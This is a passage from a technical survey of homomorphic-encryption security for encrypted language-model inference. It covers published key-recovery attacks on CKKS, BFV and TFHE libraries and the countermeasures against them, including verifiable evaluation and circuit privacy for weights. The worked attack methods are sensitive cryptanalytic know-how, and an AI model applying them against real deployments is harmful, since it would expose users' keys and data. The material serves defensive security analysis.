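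Guo and colleagues used N = 16,384, s = 30 and T = 2⁵⁷, which takes only 57 doublings. By their formulas, f/T has a standard deviation of about 0.1, so rounding gives e exactly. They recovered the key from one shared result in all 100 trials. Preparing the ciphertext took 2.7 seconds on a desktop computer, and finding the key took about a minute. Raising s doesn't prevent the attack, because the attacker can compensate with a few more doublings. The attack was just as quick when the client had measured the noise for 15 additions and the attacker performed 2⁴⁵.

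They also broke a precaution against averaging, in which the client derives f from the ciphertext so that repeated requests for the same decryption return the same noise. The attacker asks for decryptions of c, 2c, 3c and so on, divides each result by its multiplier, and averages them. This attack takes millions of shared results against HElib's strict bound.

Measuring the noise during decryption is no safer. If the inputs are real numbers, the imaginary parts of a CKKS result should be zero, so the client can treat any nonzero values there as noise and scale the noise it adds to match. Li and colleagues evaluated x₁² − x₂ on the inputs (0, 0) and (100, 10,000). Both give 0, but the released values were more than 100 times larger for the second pair, so an attacker can tell which pair the client encrypted. Checri, Clet and colleagues (2026), in *Impossibility of CPAD security for a class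 of FHE schemes*, used this weakness to recover the full key from OpenFHE's version of the method. The attack takes a matter of hours on an average laptop.

### Wrong answers from exact schemes

BGV, BFV and TFHE clients remove all the noise when decryption succeeds, so for three years after the 2021 paper many cryptographers believed these schemes were safe. But the proof assumes that decryption practically never fails. When the noise grows too large, the client reads a wrong digit, as in the last row of the first section's table, and that digit depends on the noise.

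An attacker can cause this on purpose. In the toy BFV scheme, an encryption of zero might have a = 417 + 862X and noise 2 − X, and therefore b = 723 + 554X. The server multiplies both halves by Δ = 100 and gets a = 700 + 200X and b = 300 + 400X. The client decrypts this to 200 + 900X and reads the digits 2 and 9, although the correct answer is zero. Since 9 equals −1 modulo 10, the client has reported the noise, 2 − X. The attacker subtracts the original b from it and gets a·s = 279 + 445X, the same equations as before.

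In *Attacks Against the IND-CPAD Security of Exact FHE Schemes*, Cheon, Choe and colleagues recovered the key from OpenFHE's BFV by doubling an encryption of zero 44 times, with N = 4,096, a 60-bit modulus and a Δ of about 2⁴⁴. Decryption was certain to fail after these doublings. An average-case estimate puts the probability of failure at one in a number with more than 50 million digits, because it treats the two ciphertexts in each addition as independent when here they are identical.

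*Practical CPAD attack on "exact" and threshold FHE schemes and libraries* (Checri, Sirdey and colleagues, 2024) describes similar attacks on SEAL, OpenFHE, Lattigo and TFHELib, run in less than an hour on an average laptop. The method, set out in *On the practical CPAD security of FHE*, first finds the size of the noise in several ciphertexts, then tests which have noise with the same sign. This leaves two systems of equations, one of which gives the key.

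TFHE bootstraps so often that noise rarely builds up, but each bootstrapping has a small chance of failing. Before it looks up the table, the server rounds each number aᵢ in the ciphertext to a much coarser scale. Anyone who has the ciphertext can compute the rounding errors rᵢ. The lookup fails when

r₁s₁ + r₂s₂ + … + rₙsₙ + e

exceeds a threshold. The secret coefficients are 0 or 1, so only the positions where sᵢ = 1 contribute. Among ciphertexts that failed, the rounding errors in those positions tend to be positive, while the errors in the other positions average zero. An attacker who collects enough failures can average the errors position by position and read off the key.

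Cheon and colleagues recovered the whole key for the default parameters of the TFHE-rs library from fewer than 256 bootstrapping failures. They simulated the failures, because a real one occurs only about once in 2⁴⁰ bootstrappings, which would take a single processor thread around 300 years. With parameters weakened so that about 1% of bootstrappings failed, they ran the attack through the library's public interface and recovered 597 of 600 key coefficients.

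The failure rates they list for 2024 are about 2⁻¹⁷ for Concrete, a compiler built on TFHE-rs, and from 2⁻³³ to 2⁻¹⁰¹ for OpenFHE's parameter sets. For an operator, the rate that matters is the one per query. A network with ten million lookups and a failure rate of 2⁻⁴⁰ fails about once in 110,000 queries, and at 2⁻⁶⁴ it fails once in almost two trillion. To use a failure, an attacker must also learn that it happened and work out which lookup was wrong. A "wrong answer" feedback button could help with the first.

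Many of these attacks stop working if failures are rare enough, and a failure rate of 2⁻¹²⁸ matches the encryption's usual security level. Larger parameters achieve this rate but slow down every lookup. Zama's *Drifting Towards Better Error Probabilities in Fully Homomorphic Encryption* describes a change to the rounding step that typically squares the failure probability, so that 2⁻⁶⁴ becomes 2⁻¹²⁸, with almost no extra computation. An auditor should ask for the failure rate of the exact parameter set and library version in use, since a service still running its 2024 configuration may have one of the old rates.

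A low failure rate does not stop every attack. Liu, Wang and Fisch (2025), in *IND-CPA-D of Relaxed Functional Bootstrapping*, recovered keys within ten minutes from a newer, much faster kind of bootstrapping, even when the chance of failure was negligible. They also propose a new rounding step that blocks this family of attacks with essentially no overhead. *How (not) to Switch FHE Schemes* (Santato and Zanotto, 2026) describes IND-CPA-D attacks on methods for converting ciphertexts between schemes, including OpenFHE's. An operator that uses CKKS for linear layers and TFHE for the rest therefore needs an analysis of the conversion as well as of the two schemes.

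### Does every service need IND-CPA-D?

Guo and colleagues argue that clients who share decrypted results need security against attackers who see those results, and that only worst-case noise bounds provide it. In their example, a company collects encrypted data from a user, sends it to a cloud service for computation, and later sees the decrypted result. The security definition lets such attackers choose the inputs and the function, so a noise estimate that assumes ordinary choices doesn't protect against them.

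Alexandru and colleagues reply that these attacks misuse the library. Adding n different ciphertexts and adding one ciphertext n times are different computations, and OpenFHE's instructions tell users to estimate the noise for the computation they will run. They also argue that a worst-case bound for one computation would not satisfy the general definition, because another computation allowed by the same parameters could produce more noise. Meeting the definition for every possible computation often requires impractically large parameters.

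They propose *application-aware* security instead. Key generation takes an extra input, the application, which lists the permitted computations and input ranges. The referee in the security game refuses everything else. Under these rules, they prove that CKKS with flooding is secure when the noise is estimated for the application alone, and that an exact scheme is secure if its failure probability is negligible for the application. An attacker using the doubling attack on BFV would have had to declare the additions in advance, and OpenFHE would then have chosen larger parameters.

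Both sides can cite the impossibility result of Checri, Clet and colleagues. It shows that no scheme can satisfy the general definition if the server adds messages by a linear operation on ciphertexts, as in the toy example. This includes the basic forms of all four main schemes, unless bootstrapping immediately follows each addition. The result supports using a narrower definition, but it also means that a service's security depends on rules that the encryption itself doesn't enforce. Alexandru and colleagues concede that no current design catches every violation, such as a user submitting the same ciphertext as several independent inputs.

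A hosted language model runs the same computation for every query, which suits the application-aware approach. But the client doesn't know the weights, so it can't estimate the noise by itself. Guo and colleagues raise this objection for private functions in general, and Alexandru and colleagues answer that private functions need a different definition. In practice the operator would have to supply the estimate, so the client would be relying on the party it wants protection from. A semi-honest operator would supply the right estimate. The client's software can also measure the noise in each result and refuse to release any result whose noise exceeds the promised bound, which by itself reveals at most one bit.

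The input range is also a weak point. A prompt that produces outliers like those in Llama-2-7B can push the network outside its declared range. The query then falls outside the application that the proof covers.

Cheon and colleagues suggest a compromise. IND-CPA is enough when only the client sees the results, so the software could ask users whether they will share outputs and add the extra protection, with its overhead, only for those who will. Threshold encryption needs the stronger definition by default, because each party publishes a partial decryption every time a result is decrypted. The same applies to the arrangements in the second section where the operator helps to decrypt.

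Other researchers consider IND-CPA-D too weak. Zama's researchers define a stricter version for attackers who partly control the randomness used in encryption, and Liu and colleagues propose another for passive attackers. Smart and Walter (2025), in *Reactive Correctness, sINDCPA-D-Security and Deterministic Evaluation for TFHE*, show that a strict enough notion of correctness implies both IND-CPA-D and Zama's version, but requires the server to randomise its computation. Randomising the computation causes problems in real deployments, so they also give a method for TFHE that needs no fresh randomness.

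IND-CPA is a reasonable requirement against a semi-honest server for a chat service whose client releases only the chosen text, provided that logs and support tickets leave out the raw scores. A service whose clients forward scores or embeddings needs flooding or rounding sized for its own network, with a worst-case bound where practical. The client's software should count the released answers and generate a new key when the count reaches k, the number the operator assumed when setting the noise. Alexandru and colleagues warn that s = 60 may be acceptable for a few decryptions but can lead to a total break after about a billion under the same key.

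## Guarding against a server that deviates from the protocol

The attacks in the previous section used only ciphertexts produced by operations the scheme allows. A malicious server can instead return any pair of polynomials as the answer, and the client's software will decrypt it into numbers.

An ordinary encrypted connection attaches an authentication tag to each message, so the receiver notices if even one bit has changed. A homomorphic scheme can't protect its ciphertexts this way, because the server has to change them to do its job. The fact that ciphertexts can be changed to alter the message inside is called *malleability*. In the toy scheme, the encryption of 3 + 2X had a = 417 + 862X and b = 23 + 754X. If the server adds 500 to b, the client decrypts 802 + 199X and reads 8 + 2X. The server can do this without knowing the key or the message, and the client sees nothing wrong.

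In a language-model service, the server can make the same change to alter the generated text. If it adds a large number to the encrypted score of one token, the client picks that token. The server could therefore end the summary with "no follow-up needed" even though it can't read the patient's history.

### A cheaper model

A dishonest operator is more likely to cheat to save money than to change a diagnosis. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) points out that someone who sends a prompt to a hosted model gets back only text. The client can't tell which model wrote it, whether the operator compressed the weights more than advertised, or whether it cut the answer short. Encryption makes cheating more tempting because it greatly slows inference. The operator can skip layers, use cruder polynomial approximations of softmax, or run a smaller model, and still return fluent text.

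### Getting the client to decrypt its own key

Crafted ciphertexts can also expose the key. *Chosen-ciphertext* security covers attackers who can get ciphertexts they made decrypted. In the *IND-CCA1* game, the attacker can request decryptions only until it receives the challenge ciphertext. It can continue afterwards in *IND-CCA2*, the definition from the first section that no homomorphic scheme can meet.

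The schemes in common use fail IND-CCA1 too. *Verifiable Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (Viand, Knabenhans and Hithnawi, 2023) outlines a simple attack by Chenal and Tang, in which the attacker submits a ciphertext whose two halves are 0 and 1. In the toy scheme, the corresponding ciphertext has b = 0 and a = 100. The client computes b + a·s = 100·s = 100 − 100X and reads the digits 1 and 9, where 9 again stands for −1, so the decrypted message is the client's own secret key, 1 − X.

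Rejecting a ciphertext that looks this odd would not protect the client, because the server can add an encryption of zero to it. Both halves then look random, and the client still reads 1 and 9. An attacker can also try to get an evaluation key decrypted, since it looks like any other ciphertext. Decrypting one reveals s² or s, which lets the attacker read the challenge.

Alexandru and colleagues call it folklore that schemes relying on the circular security assumption can't be IND-CCA1 secure. Walter, in *What Have SNARGs Ever Done for FHE?*, notes that Manulis and Nguyen disproved this for schemes with public bootstrapping keys. Manulis and Nguyen's constructions add proofs and extra checks on the input ciphertexts, so an attacker can't simply submit an evaluation key for decryption. In their talk *FHE Beyond IND-CCA1 Security*, Manulis and Nguyen (2024) ask whether chosen-plaintext security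 is enough in practice and answer "No!", followed by "(It depends)".

### Leaking the key through reactions

Few clients send decrypted values back to a server, but many react to wrong ones, and that reaction can reveal part of the secret key. In the toy scheme, suppose the server computes a correct answer with little noise, then adds 40 to a and 20 to b before returning the ciphertext. This adds 20 + 40·s to the decrypted value, so the first coefficient shifts by 60 if the first key coefficient is 1, by 20 if it is 0, and by −20 if it is −1. Only a shift of 60 crosses the rounding threshold of 50. The other coefficients shift by at most 40 and still round correctly. If the client reports an error, the first key coefficient is therefore 1. If not, the server repeats the test with −20 in place of 20, which causes an error only if the coefficient is −1.

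Two reactions per coefficient are therefore always enough, or about 131,000 reactions for a key with N = 65,536. The server can also recover half the coefficients this way and compute the rest. By the earlier hand estimate, finding the remaining 32,768 coefficients in the CKKS example takes about 2⁶⁶ operations, compared with 2¹³⁵ for the full key.

A server can also cause failures by making the noise overflow. Viand and colleagues point out that implementers usually leave little spare room for noise, so unusually large weights are often enough to cause an overflow. The client then decrypts a meaningless result and either requests a new run or gives up, and the server can observe either reaction.

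### What a chat service shows the server

In the usual chat design, with a round trip for every token, the server sees more than the ciphertexts.

| What the server sees | What it can learn | Does IND-CPA cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Content of each returned ciphertext | nothing, if the scores were honest | yes |
| Number of rounds | length of the answer | no, the definition ignores length |
| Time between rounds and between questions | speed of the client's device, time spent reading | no, the game has no clock |
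| A retry | that the answer looked wrong | no, the attacker never sees a reaction |
| The moment of stopping | when the client picked the end-of-answer token | no, it depends on a decrypted result |

An honest-but-curious server learns only the answer's length from the moment of stopping, but a malicious server can use it to read the key. It starts from the same encryption of s as in the simple attack above, with a = Δ and b = 0. With the same operations that rearrange numbers during bootstrapping, the server can move five key coefficients into chosen positions and combine them into one encrypted number:

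c = (s₀ + 1) + 3(s₁ + 1) + 9(s₂ + 1) + 27(s₃ + 1) + 81(s₄ + 1).

Each combination of values for the five key coefficients gives a different c from 0 to 242. The server runs the real model, but in round r, counting from 0, it adds a large multiple of r + ½ − c to the score of the end-of-answer token. This makes the score very negative until r reaches c, so the client continues. In round c the score becomes very positive and the client stops. The server works out the five coefficients from the number of rounds, while the client sees fluent text of an unusual length.

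Learning half of the key in this way takes about 6,600 answers. At the 33 seconds per token that Park and colleagues reported, each answer would take about 67 minutes on average, and the whole attack about ten months of continuous use. This is slow for a single doctor, but a hospital whose staff share one key could run many queries in parallel, which would shorten the attack, as would faster hardware.

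### Making the client's behaviour uniform

The client can prevent much of this without the operator's help. It can run the same number of rounds for every answer, sending encryptions of a dummy token after the real answer has ended, and reply after a fixed delay. It should never retry automatically or report an error to the server. If a result looks implausible, the client can warn the user on screen and keep sending dummies.

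At 33 seconds per token, padding a 50-token answer to a fixed length of 256 tokens adds almost two hours. Users also react in ways that software can't hide, such as moving to another service after several garbled answers. Changing the key for each conversation limits what the server can learn from such reactions.

Uniform behaviour still leaves a gap in the proof. A malicious server can craft scores that make the chosen token depend on the client's key s. The client then encrypts a message that depends on s, which the IND-CPA game doesn't cover. Walter describes a definition that closely matches this loop, *FuncCPA*, in which the attacker submits a ciphertext and a function and receives a fresh encryption of the function's value on the decrypted message. Choosing the tokens on the server avoids the problem, because the client then sends nothing back.

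### Proving the evaluation

None of these measures shows that the server ran the right model. *Verifiable* homomorphic encryption adds a proof of correct evaluation to the answer. Because the evaluation uses the operator's weights, the proof should be *zero-knowledge*, meaning that it reveals nothing except that the evaluation was correct.

Such proofs rely on checks at random points. Suppose the server claims that c is the product of the polynomials a and b. It also supplies a polynomial k such that a·b = c + k·(X^N + 1). The verifier picks a random number r and checks that

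a(r)·b(r) = c(r) + k(r)·(r^N + 1).

If the claim is false, the two sides are different polynomials of degree below 2N, so they agree at fewer than 2N points. With N = 8,192 and a 64-bit prime modulus, a false claim passes with probability below 2⁻⁵⁰, and checking at more points lowers this probability further. In practice, the prover first fixes its polynomials with a short hash-based commitment, so the verifier doesn't have to read them in full.

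Multiplication is easier to prove than the division with rounding that follows most multiplications, because division with rounding isn't a polynomial operation. Besides proving the arithmetic, the prover has to show that each of the N remainders lies in the allowed range. The table compares the proving time with the time the computation itself takes.

| Computation | Time to compute | Time to prove | Ratio |
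|---|---|---|---|
| One BGV squaring with noise flooding (2023) | 14 ms | 7 to 145 minutes | 32,000 or more |
| One TFHE bootstrapping (2026) | 71 ms | 7.3 s | about 100 |
| CKKS network with 192 multiplications (2026) | at most 11 s | 5 min 54 s | 30 or more |
| Qwen2.5-32B on 4,096 tokens, unencrypted (2026) | about 2 s | 92.5 s | 41 to 50 |

The first row comes from Viand and colleagues, who compared four proof systems. The TFHE figures come from *Northstar* (Yeoh, Eloul and colleagues, 2026), which compares its proof time with the time needed to evaluate one encrypted logic gate. An earlier system by Zama needed 25 minutes for the same proof. A rival system, HasteBoots, takes only 3.25 seconds, but its proof is 162.5 megabytes, compared with 0.84 megabytes for Northstar. Proving a network's ten million lookups at Northstar's speed would take one machine 2.3 years, and the proofs would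 take up 8.4 terabytes unless they were combined.

The CKKS row uses networks tested in *Batch, Pack, and Prove* (Cascudo, Costache and colleagues, 2026), with two hidden layers, 30 inputs and 2 outputs. The proof time is for a single processor thread and covers only the range proofs, which take up most of the proving time. The computing time assumes the 59 milliseconds per multiplication that Chen and colleagues measured at twice the ring degree. The Cascudo team's 2025 method would have needed at least 80 minutes for the same network, using 48 threads. These networks are shallow enough to run without bootstrapping, which a language model can't avoid.

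Solberg's system can prove inference on full-size models when the prover sees the prompt. Each proof is 135 megabytes, takes 19 seconds to check on one processor core and costs 6.4 cents. A proof for encrypted inference has to cover the computation on ciphertexts, which is already about ten thousand times slower than ordinary inference. If proving takes 100 times as long as computing, proving encrypted inference would take about a million times as long as ordinary inference.

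Another approach is to compute the proof under encryption, so that it covers the messages instead of the much larger ciphertexts. This can be faster, but Cascudo and colleagues explain that it doesn't work for CKKS and that the client has to decrypt the proof to check it. Whether the client accepts the proof is then another reaction the server can exploit. Checking a proof about ciphertexts requires no secret, so the client can reject a bad answer before decrypting it, without revealing anything about its key.

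### What a proof has to cover

A server that chooses its own weights must prove both that it followed the prescribed operations and that the weights lie in a permitted range. Viand and colleagues give the example of a layer that multiplies the input x by weights w₁ and adds w₂. A server that sets w₁ to zero can set w₂ to anything, including a ciphertext designed to attack the key, and still truthfully prove that it evaluated the layer.

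Walter reports that Manulis and Nguyen showed that adding a proof of correct computation to an IND-CPA secure scheme does not guarantee IND-CCA1 security, because the server can alter the client's ciphertext first and then compute correctly on the altered version. This refuted a claim by Viand and colleagues. *Fully Homomorphic Encryption Beyond IND-CCA1 Security* (2024) therefore defines *verified chosen-ciphertext* security (vCCA), which requires every evaluated ciphertext to be "linked" to the original inputs. According to Walter, this means that an algorithm must be able to recover the function and the input ciphertexts from the result. The constructions that achieve vCCA need proofs that the inputs are well formed, and proof systems with properties that most practical ones lack.

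An inference client can more easily link a returned ciphertext to its inputs, because it made the input ciphertexts and can keep a copy. Walter's definition, *semi-active* security, uses this link. The attacker may submit any ciphertext for decryption but must state which function and which earlier ciphertexts produced it, and decryption can check that statement. An IND-CPA secure scheme with a proof of correct evaluation meets the definition. Semi-active security is strictly weaker than vCCA, but it fits a service where one client encrypts, remembers its queries and decrypts. So far it applies only to exact schemes, so services using CKKS, which is approximate, can't rely on it yet.

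The proof must also identify the model. Otherwise, it shows only that some set of weights gives this answer. To fix this, the operator can publish a *commitment*, a short value that fixes the weights without revealing them. Viand and colleagues suggest that the client first test the model on questions with known answers, and that every later proof show that the server used the committed weights. The commitment prevents the operator from swapping the model later, but the client still has to judge from the tests how good the model is.

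Keeping the committed weights secret over many proofs takes extra care. Sable's proofs aren't zero-knowledge, and Solberg calculates that they would leak a closed model's weights after about 20,000 proofs. FlashProve, a system from Anthropic that Solberg compares with Sable, hides the weights, but its commitment can serve at most 688,127 batches of proofs. For Llama 4, which has 400 billion parameters, it takes 58.8 seconds to prove a single next token after a 1,024-token prompt and about 21 seconds to check the proof, according to Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues (2026) in *Maverick*. Neither system works on encrypted prompts. Cascudo and colleagues leave private weights to future work, though they expect standard techniques to be enough.

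If the weights are public, the client can do some of the checking itself. In Merbaum and colleagues' system, the server does the matrix multiplications, and the client does the rest of the computation and checks the products at random positions. With this method, a laptop or desktop received 7 to 33 verified tokens per second from Llama 4, but the server saw the prompt. A second mode hides the prompt behind random masks but needs a very fast connection.

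### Cheaper checks

Some schemes, like Sperling and Kulkarni's defence against weight theft, rely on test values hidden in the ciphertext. These values are hard to protect because a server that can compute any function under encryption can also compute on them. VERITAS is a well-known scheme of this kind, and Merbaum and colleagues report that researchers broke its main encodings for fully homomorphic encryption. *Cryptanalysis on Lightweight Verifiable Homomorphic Encryption* (2025) examines such schemes. A buyer should ask whether the operator's method has withstood these attacks.

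Spot checks mix whole test queries in with the real ones. Because the queries are encrypted, the server can't distinguish a test prompt from a real prompt of the same length, so it can't behave well only when tested. If it cheats on a fraction p of queries, t tests catch it at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵗ. A 95% chance of catching it takes about 60 tests at p = 5% and about 300 at p = 1%. Each test is a full encrypted query, and someone other than the operator, such as an auditor with access to the weights, has to supply the right answers. Comparisons must also allow for CKKS errors. Spot checks work well against an operator that routinely cheats to save money, but they are unlikely to catch a single altered answer to one patient.

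In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) make a similar trade-off for unencrypted models. Their proofs take milliseconds instead of minutes but are less certain to catch cheating. They consider this suitable when clients send many queries or the operator is penalized if caught.

The client can also send the same ciphertexts to several servers and take the majority answer, as Ballandras and colleagues propose for TFHE. Every server then needs the weights, and the cheating servers must be in the minority. If the client compares ciphertexts, the servers also need compatible hardware, because rounding differences can make ARM and x86 machines return different ciphertexts that decrypt to the same answer.

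Attested hardware is the most practical remedy for larger computations, with the server evaluating the ciphertexts inside a trusted execution environment. In Viand and colleagues' tests, this took 1.26 seconds for the squaring in the table's first row, about 90 times as long as the bare computation but 350 times faster than the quickest proof. The environment's signed statement of its code can also include a hash of the weights, computed with a secret random value so that nobody can check guesses at the weights against it.

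In 2023, Viand and colleagues judged that the attestation part of this hardware had mostly resisted practical attacks. Yeoh and colleagues cite attacks from 2025 and 2026 that go through the machine's memory and undermine both integrity and privacy. An operator that runs its own machines has the physical access such attacks may need. Homomorphic encryption limits the damage, since a broken enclave exposes only ciphertexts. But the operator could then return crafted answers with valid signatures, so a client should keep its rounds and reactions uniform even when the hardware passes attestation.

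## Hiding the weights in the returned ciphertext

The operator wants the client to learn the decrypted answer and nothing else about the weights. Ring-LWE can't provide this, because it protects messages only from parties without the secret key, and the client made that key. The client also made every ciphertext and evaluation key used in the computation, so the operator's weights are the only input to the returned ciphertext that the client doesn't know.

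### Solving for the weights

Take a model that consists of one weighted sum with two secret weights, w₁ and w₂. The client sends the two toy ciphertexts from the first section. One encrypts x = 3 + 2X and has a₁ = 417 + 862X, and the other encrypts y = 1 + 4X and has a₂ = 138 + 305X. The operator's weights are 3 and 2, so the server returns

a′ = 3·a₁ + 2·a₂ = 527 + 196X

b′ = 3·b₁ + 2·b₂ = 385 + 724X.

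The client decrypts this to 108 + 393X and reads the answer, 1 + 4X. If the weights are digits, ten different pairs give this answer. Weights of 0 and 1, for example, simply return y. But the client also has a′, which gives two equations modulo 1000:

417w₁ + 138w₂ = 527

862w₁ + 305w₂ = 196

Eliminating one unknown at a time gives 229w₁ = 687 and 229w₂ = 458, so the weights are 3 and 2. The client didn't need its secret key for this.

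In a ring of degree N, one returned ciphertext gives the client N equations. If each weight multiplies a whole ciphertext, that is enough to solve for up to N weights. In packed layers, the server multiplies each of k input ciphertexts by a polynomial of N weights, so there are k·N unknowns. The weights stay the same between queries, so k queries give enough equations.

The weights of a deep network are harder to solve for because rounding, products of ciphertexts and bootstrapping make the equations nonlinear. The client can still test guesses, because homomorphic evaluation normally uses no randomness. It can run a candidate model on its own ciphertexts, with the same software and hardware, and check whether the result matches the server's exactly. If the operator retrained only the last layer of a public model, the weights are easier to recover, because the client can run the public layers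 itself and has only one linear layer left to solve for.

### Why a fresh mask is not enough

The server can hide a′ by adding a fresh encryption of zero, which it builds from encryptions of zero that the client supplies with its keys. Suppose the fresh encryption has a₀ = 364 + 591X and noise of 1 in the first coefficient. The server then returns a = 891 + 787X, which looks random to the client and no longer gives usable equations.

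But the client can decrypt. It gets 109 + 393X, subtracts the scaled answer 100 + 400X, and finds a noise of 9 and −7. It knows the noise it put into x (2 and −1) and into y (1 and −2). Apart from the mask's noise, which is at most 1 in size here, the weights must therefore satisfy

2w₁ + w₂ ≈ 9

−w₁ − 2w₂ ≈ −7.

Of the ten pairs that fit the answer, only 3 and 2 come within 1 of both numbers.

Larger rings make the weights easier to recover, because every coefficient gives another reading of them. At N = 8,192, suppose the client's own noise has a standard deviation of 3.2 and the mask's is ten times as large. An ordinary least-squares fit for a few dozen weights then has an error of about 0.11 per weight, so rounding to whole numbers recovers nearly all of them.

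Doettling (2025) makes the same point for GSW in the lecture slides *Applications of Smoothing. Statistical Security in Lattice Schemes and Entropic Hardness*. After the server re-randomises a ciphertext, the first component is close to uniform, but the error still depends on the computation. Doettling remedies this by adding another error large enough to drown the old one.

### What circuit privacy requires

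*Circuit privacy* means that the key holder can learn nothing about the function from the returned ciphertext except the function's output. Kluczniak (2024), in *Circuit Privacy for FHEW/TFHE-Style Fully Homomorphic Encryption in Practice*, defines it using a simulator that receives only the evaluation keys and the output message. The simulator must produce a ciphertext that even an observer with the secret key can't distinguish from the server's.

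The toy server fails this test. Weights of 3 and 2 give the same answer as weights of 0 and 1, so the simulator receives the same input in both cases and has to imitate two ciphertexts that the client can easily tell apart.

Closeness here means *statistical distance*, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities that two distributions give to each outcome. At a distance of 2⁻⁴⁰ (40-bit statistical security), no observer, whatever its computing power, can improve its chance of telling the two apart by more than 2⁻⁴⁰. As with the client's flooding, designers often accept less here than the 128 bits they require of the encryption, typically 40 or 80. The distances add up over many answers, so 40 bits fall to about 20 after a million answers.

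Some earlier definitions give the simulator the size of the computation, but Kluczniak's doesn't. A service that follows his definition therefore also has to hide the depth of the network, for example by reducing every answer to the same modulus before sending it. The definition doesn't cover response time, so a server that skips zero weights to save time can still reveal how many there are by how quickly it responds.

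### Flooding by the server

Gentry's original method adds the fresh encryption of zero and a very large random error to the returned ciphertext. Clients use the same technique, noise flooding, to protect their keys when they share results, but here the server adds the noise to protect the weights.

In the toy scheme, noise must stay below 50, so suppose the server adds a random whole number from −40 to 40 to the first coefficient. With weights 3 and 2, the noise of 8 becomes a number from −32 to 48. With weights 0 and 1, the noise of 1 becomes a number from −39 to 41. If the weights are 3 and 2, the result falls between 42 and 48 in 7 cases out of 81, which rules out 0 and 1.

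In general, let B₁ bound the noise left by the computation and let the server draw the flood evenly from −B₂ to B₂. Two models with the same answer then have a statistical distance of at most about B₁/B₂ in each coefficient. For N coefficients and T answers, s bits of security therefore require

B₂ = B₁ · N · T · 2ˢ.

The table gives the extra room this takes in the modulus at N = 65,536.

| Statistical security | One answer | A million answers |
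|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 56 bits | 76 bits |
| 80 bits | 96 bits | 116 bits |
| 128 bits | 144 bits | 164 bits |

These figures are about twice those for the client's flooding at the same s. The earlier formula measures the attacker's advantage by the square of the noise-to-flood ratio, and an operator that accepts that measure can roughly halve the exponent s.

With large rings, BGV and BFV can accommodate flooding. Even 164 bits amount to less than three levels of 58 bits, and the server needs them only once, after the last multiplication by a weight. If too little modulus remains at that point, the server can bootstrap once more before flooding. It can also shrink the ciphertext after flooding to save bandwidth, since shrinking doesn't use the weights and so can't reveal anything new about them.

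As with the client's flooding, B₁ has to be a true upper bound and not an estimate from a trial run.

In TFHE the modulus is usually only 64 bits, too small for a large noise flood. Bootstrapping leaves errors of about 2²⁶, so Kluczniak estimates that 80 bits of statistical security would require a flood of 2¹⁰⁶ and a 110-bit modulus. Keys would grow from 399 to 6,278 megabytes, and each bootstrapping would take at least 4.3 times as many polynomial multiplications, in a ring twice as large. Even then, the encryption would fall short of 128-bit security unless the ring were doubled again.

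### Washing the ciphertext in several rounds

In 2016, Léo Ducas and Damien Stehlé replaced the single large flood of noise with several small ones. The server adds a fresh encryption of zero and a small flood to the ciphertext, bootstraps the result, and repeats. Cryptographers call this kind of procedure *sanitisation*, and they call this version the washing machine.

In the toy example, the first flood leaves the two pairs of weights distinguishable in only 7 of 81 cases. In the other 74, the noise could equally well have come from either pair. Since the mask already hides a′, the two ciphertexts then have the same distribution, and bootstrapping can't restore the difference between them. The next round acts on the remaining 7 cases in the same way. If every round has the same odds, the distance after k rounds is at most (7/81)ᵏ, which falls below 2⁻⁴⁰ at k = 12.

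Ducas and Stehlé suggested 8 to 16 rounds for FHEW, a scheme closely related to TFHE, and warned that their estimate was rough. Kluczniak analysed the problem more rigorously and found that their parameters can't provide circuit privacy. Bootstrapping in a ring of degree 1,024 fails with a probability of around 2⁻³³, and a failure can depend on the noise the server is trying to hide, so no number of rounds brings the security above about 30 bits. In a ring of degree 2,048, he found parameters that reach 80 bits in 5 rounds, or in 12 rounds in a version that uses floating-point arithmetic.

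### Randomising the multiplication

The client can learn the weights from the noise because the server always multiplies by a given weight in the same way. Suppose the client has sent encryptions of m, 2m and 4m, with noises e₀, e₁ and e₂. To multiply m by 6, the server adds the encryptions of 2m and 4m, and the result has noise e₁ + e₂. To multiply by 5, it adds the encryptions of m and 4m, and the result has noise e₀ + e₂. The client knows all three noises, so it can tell which sum it received.

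If the digits don't have to be 0 or 1, however, there are many ways to write 6. It is 2·1 + 2·2 + 0·4, and also −2·1 + 0·2 + 2·4. Bourse, del Pino and colleagues (2016), in *FHE Circuit Privacy Almost for Free*, let the server choose the digits x₀, x₁ and x₂ at random, with small digits more likely than large ones, and add a little extra noise y. The result has noise

x₀e₀ + x₁e₁ + x₂e₂ + y.

If the random digits vary enough, this sum provably has almost exactly the same distribution for every weight. The digit combinations that represent a weight of 5 form the same regular grid as those for 6, only shifted, and a bell curve much wider than the grid's spacing covers both grids equally well.

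The spread of the digits only has to grow with the square root of the security level. Under Kluczniak's version of the condition, with his parameters, going from 80 to 128 bits of security widens the bell curve by about a fifth, while flooding would need noise 2⁴⁸ times larger.

Bourse and colleagues worked with GSW without bootstrapping, for functions of limited depth, and gave no concrete parameters. GSW ciphertexts are also far too large for neural networks, but TFHE uses the ring version of GSW multiplication inside every bootstrapping.

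Kluczniak put the randomised digits there. The main obstacle was that nobody had proved the necessary lemma for rings. His bootstrapping avoids this problem by extracting the one coefficient that carries the message as a plain LWE ciphertext. It then hides the a-part with a fresh encryption of zero, so the proof only has to cover the noise in a single coefficient. The table gives his measurements on a laptop processor for 80-bit statistical security.

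| Method | Time to sanitise one ciphertext | Ordinary bootstrapping | Keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washing, 5 rounds | 2.03 s | 0.14 s | 399 MB |
| Washing, 12 rounds, floating point | 7.10 s | 0.27 s | 293 MB |
| Randomised digits | 1.36 s | 0.14 s | 399 MB |
| Randomised digits, floating point | 1.33 s | 0.27 s | 293 MB |

A faster method of drawing the random digits, which his proof doesn't strictly cover, reduces the last two times to 1.01 and 0.91 seconds. In a network with millions of lookups, only the bootstrappings that produce the final answer need the slow version, because the client never sees the other ciphertexts.

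Bourse and Izabachène independently randomised TFHE bootstrapping in 2022. Their method needs an extra key of at least 677 megabytes and a large supply of random ciphertexts. Generating enough of these for one bootstrapping would take 7.6 hours. With most of the randomness prepared in advance, a bootstrapping takes 4.68 seconds, according to Kluczniak.

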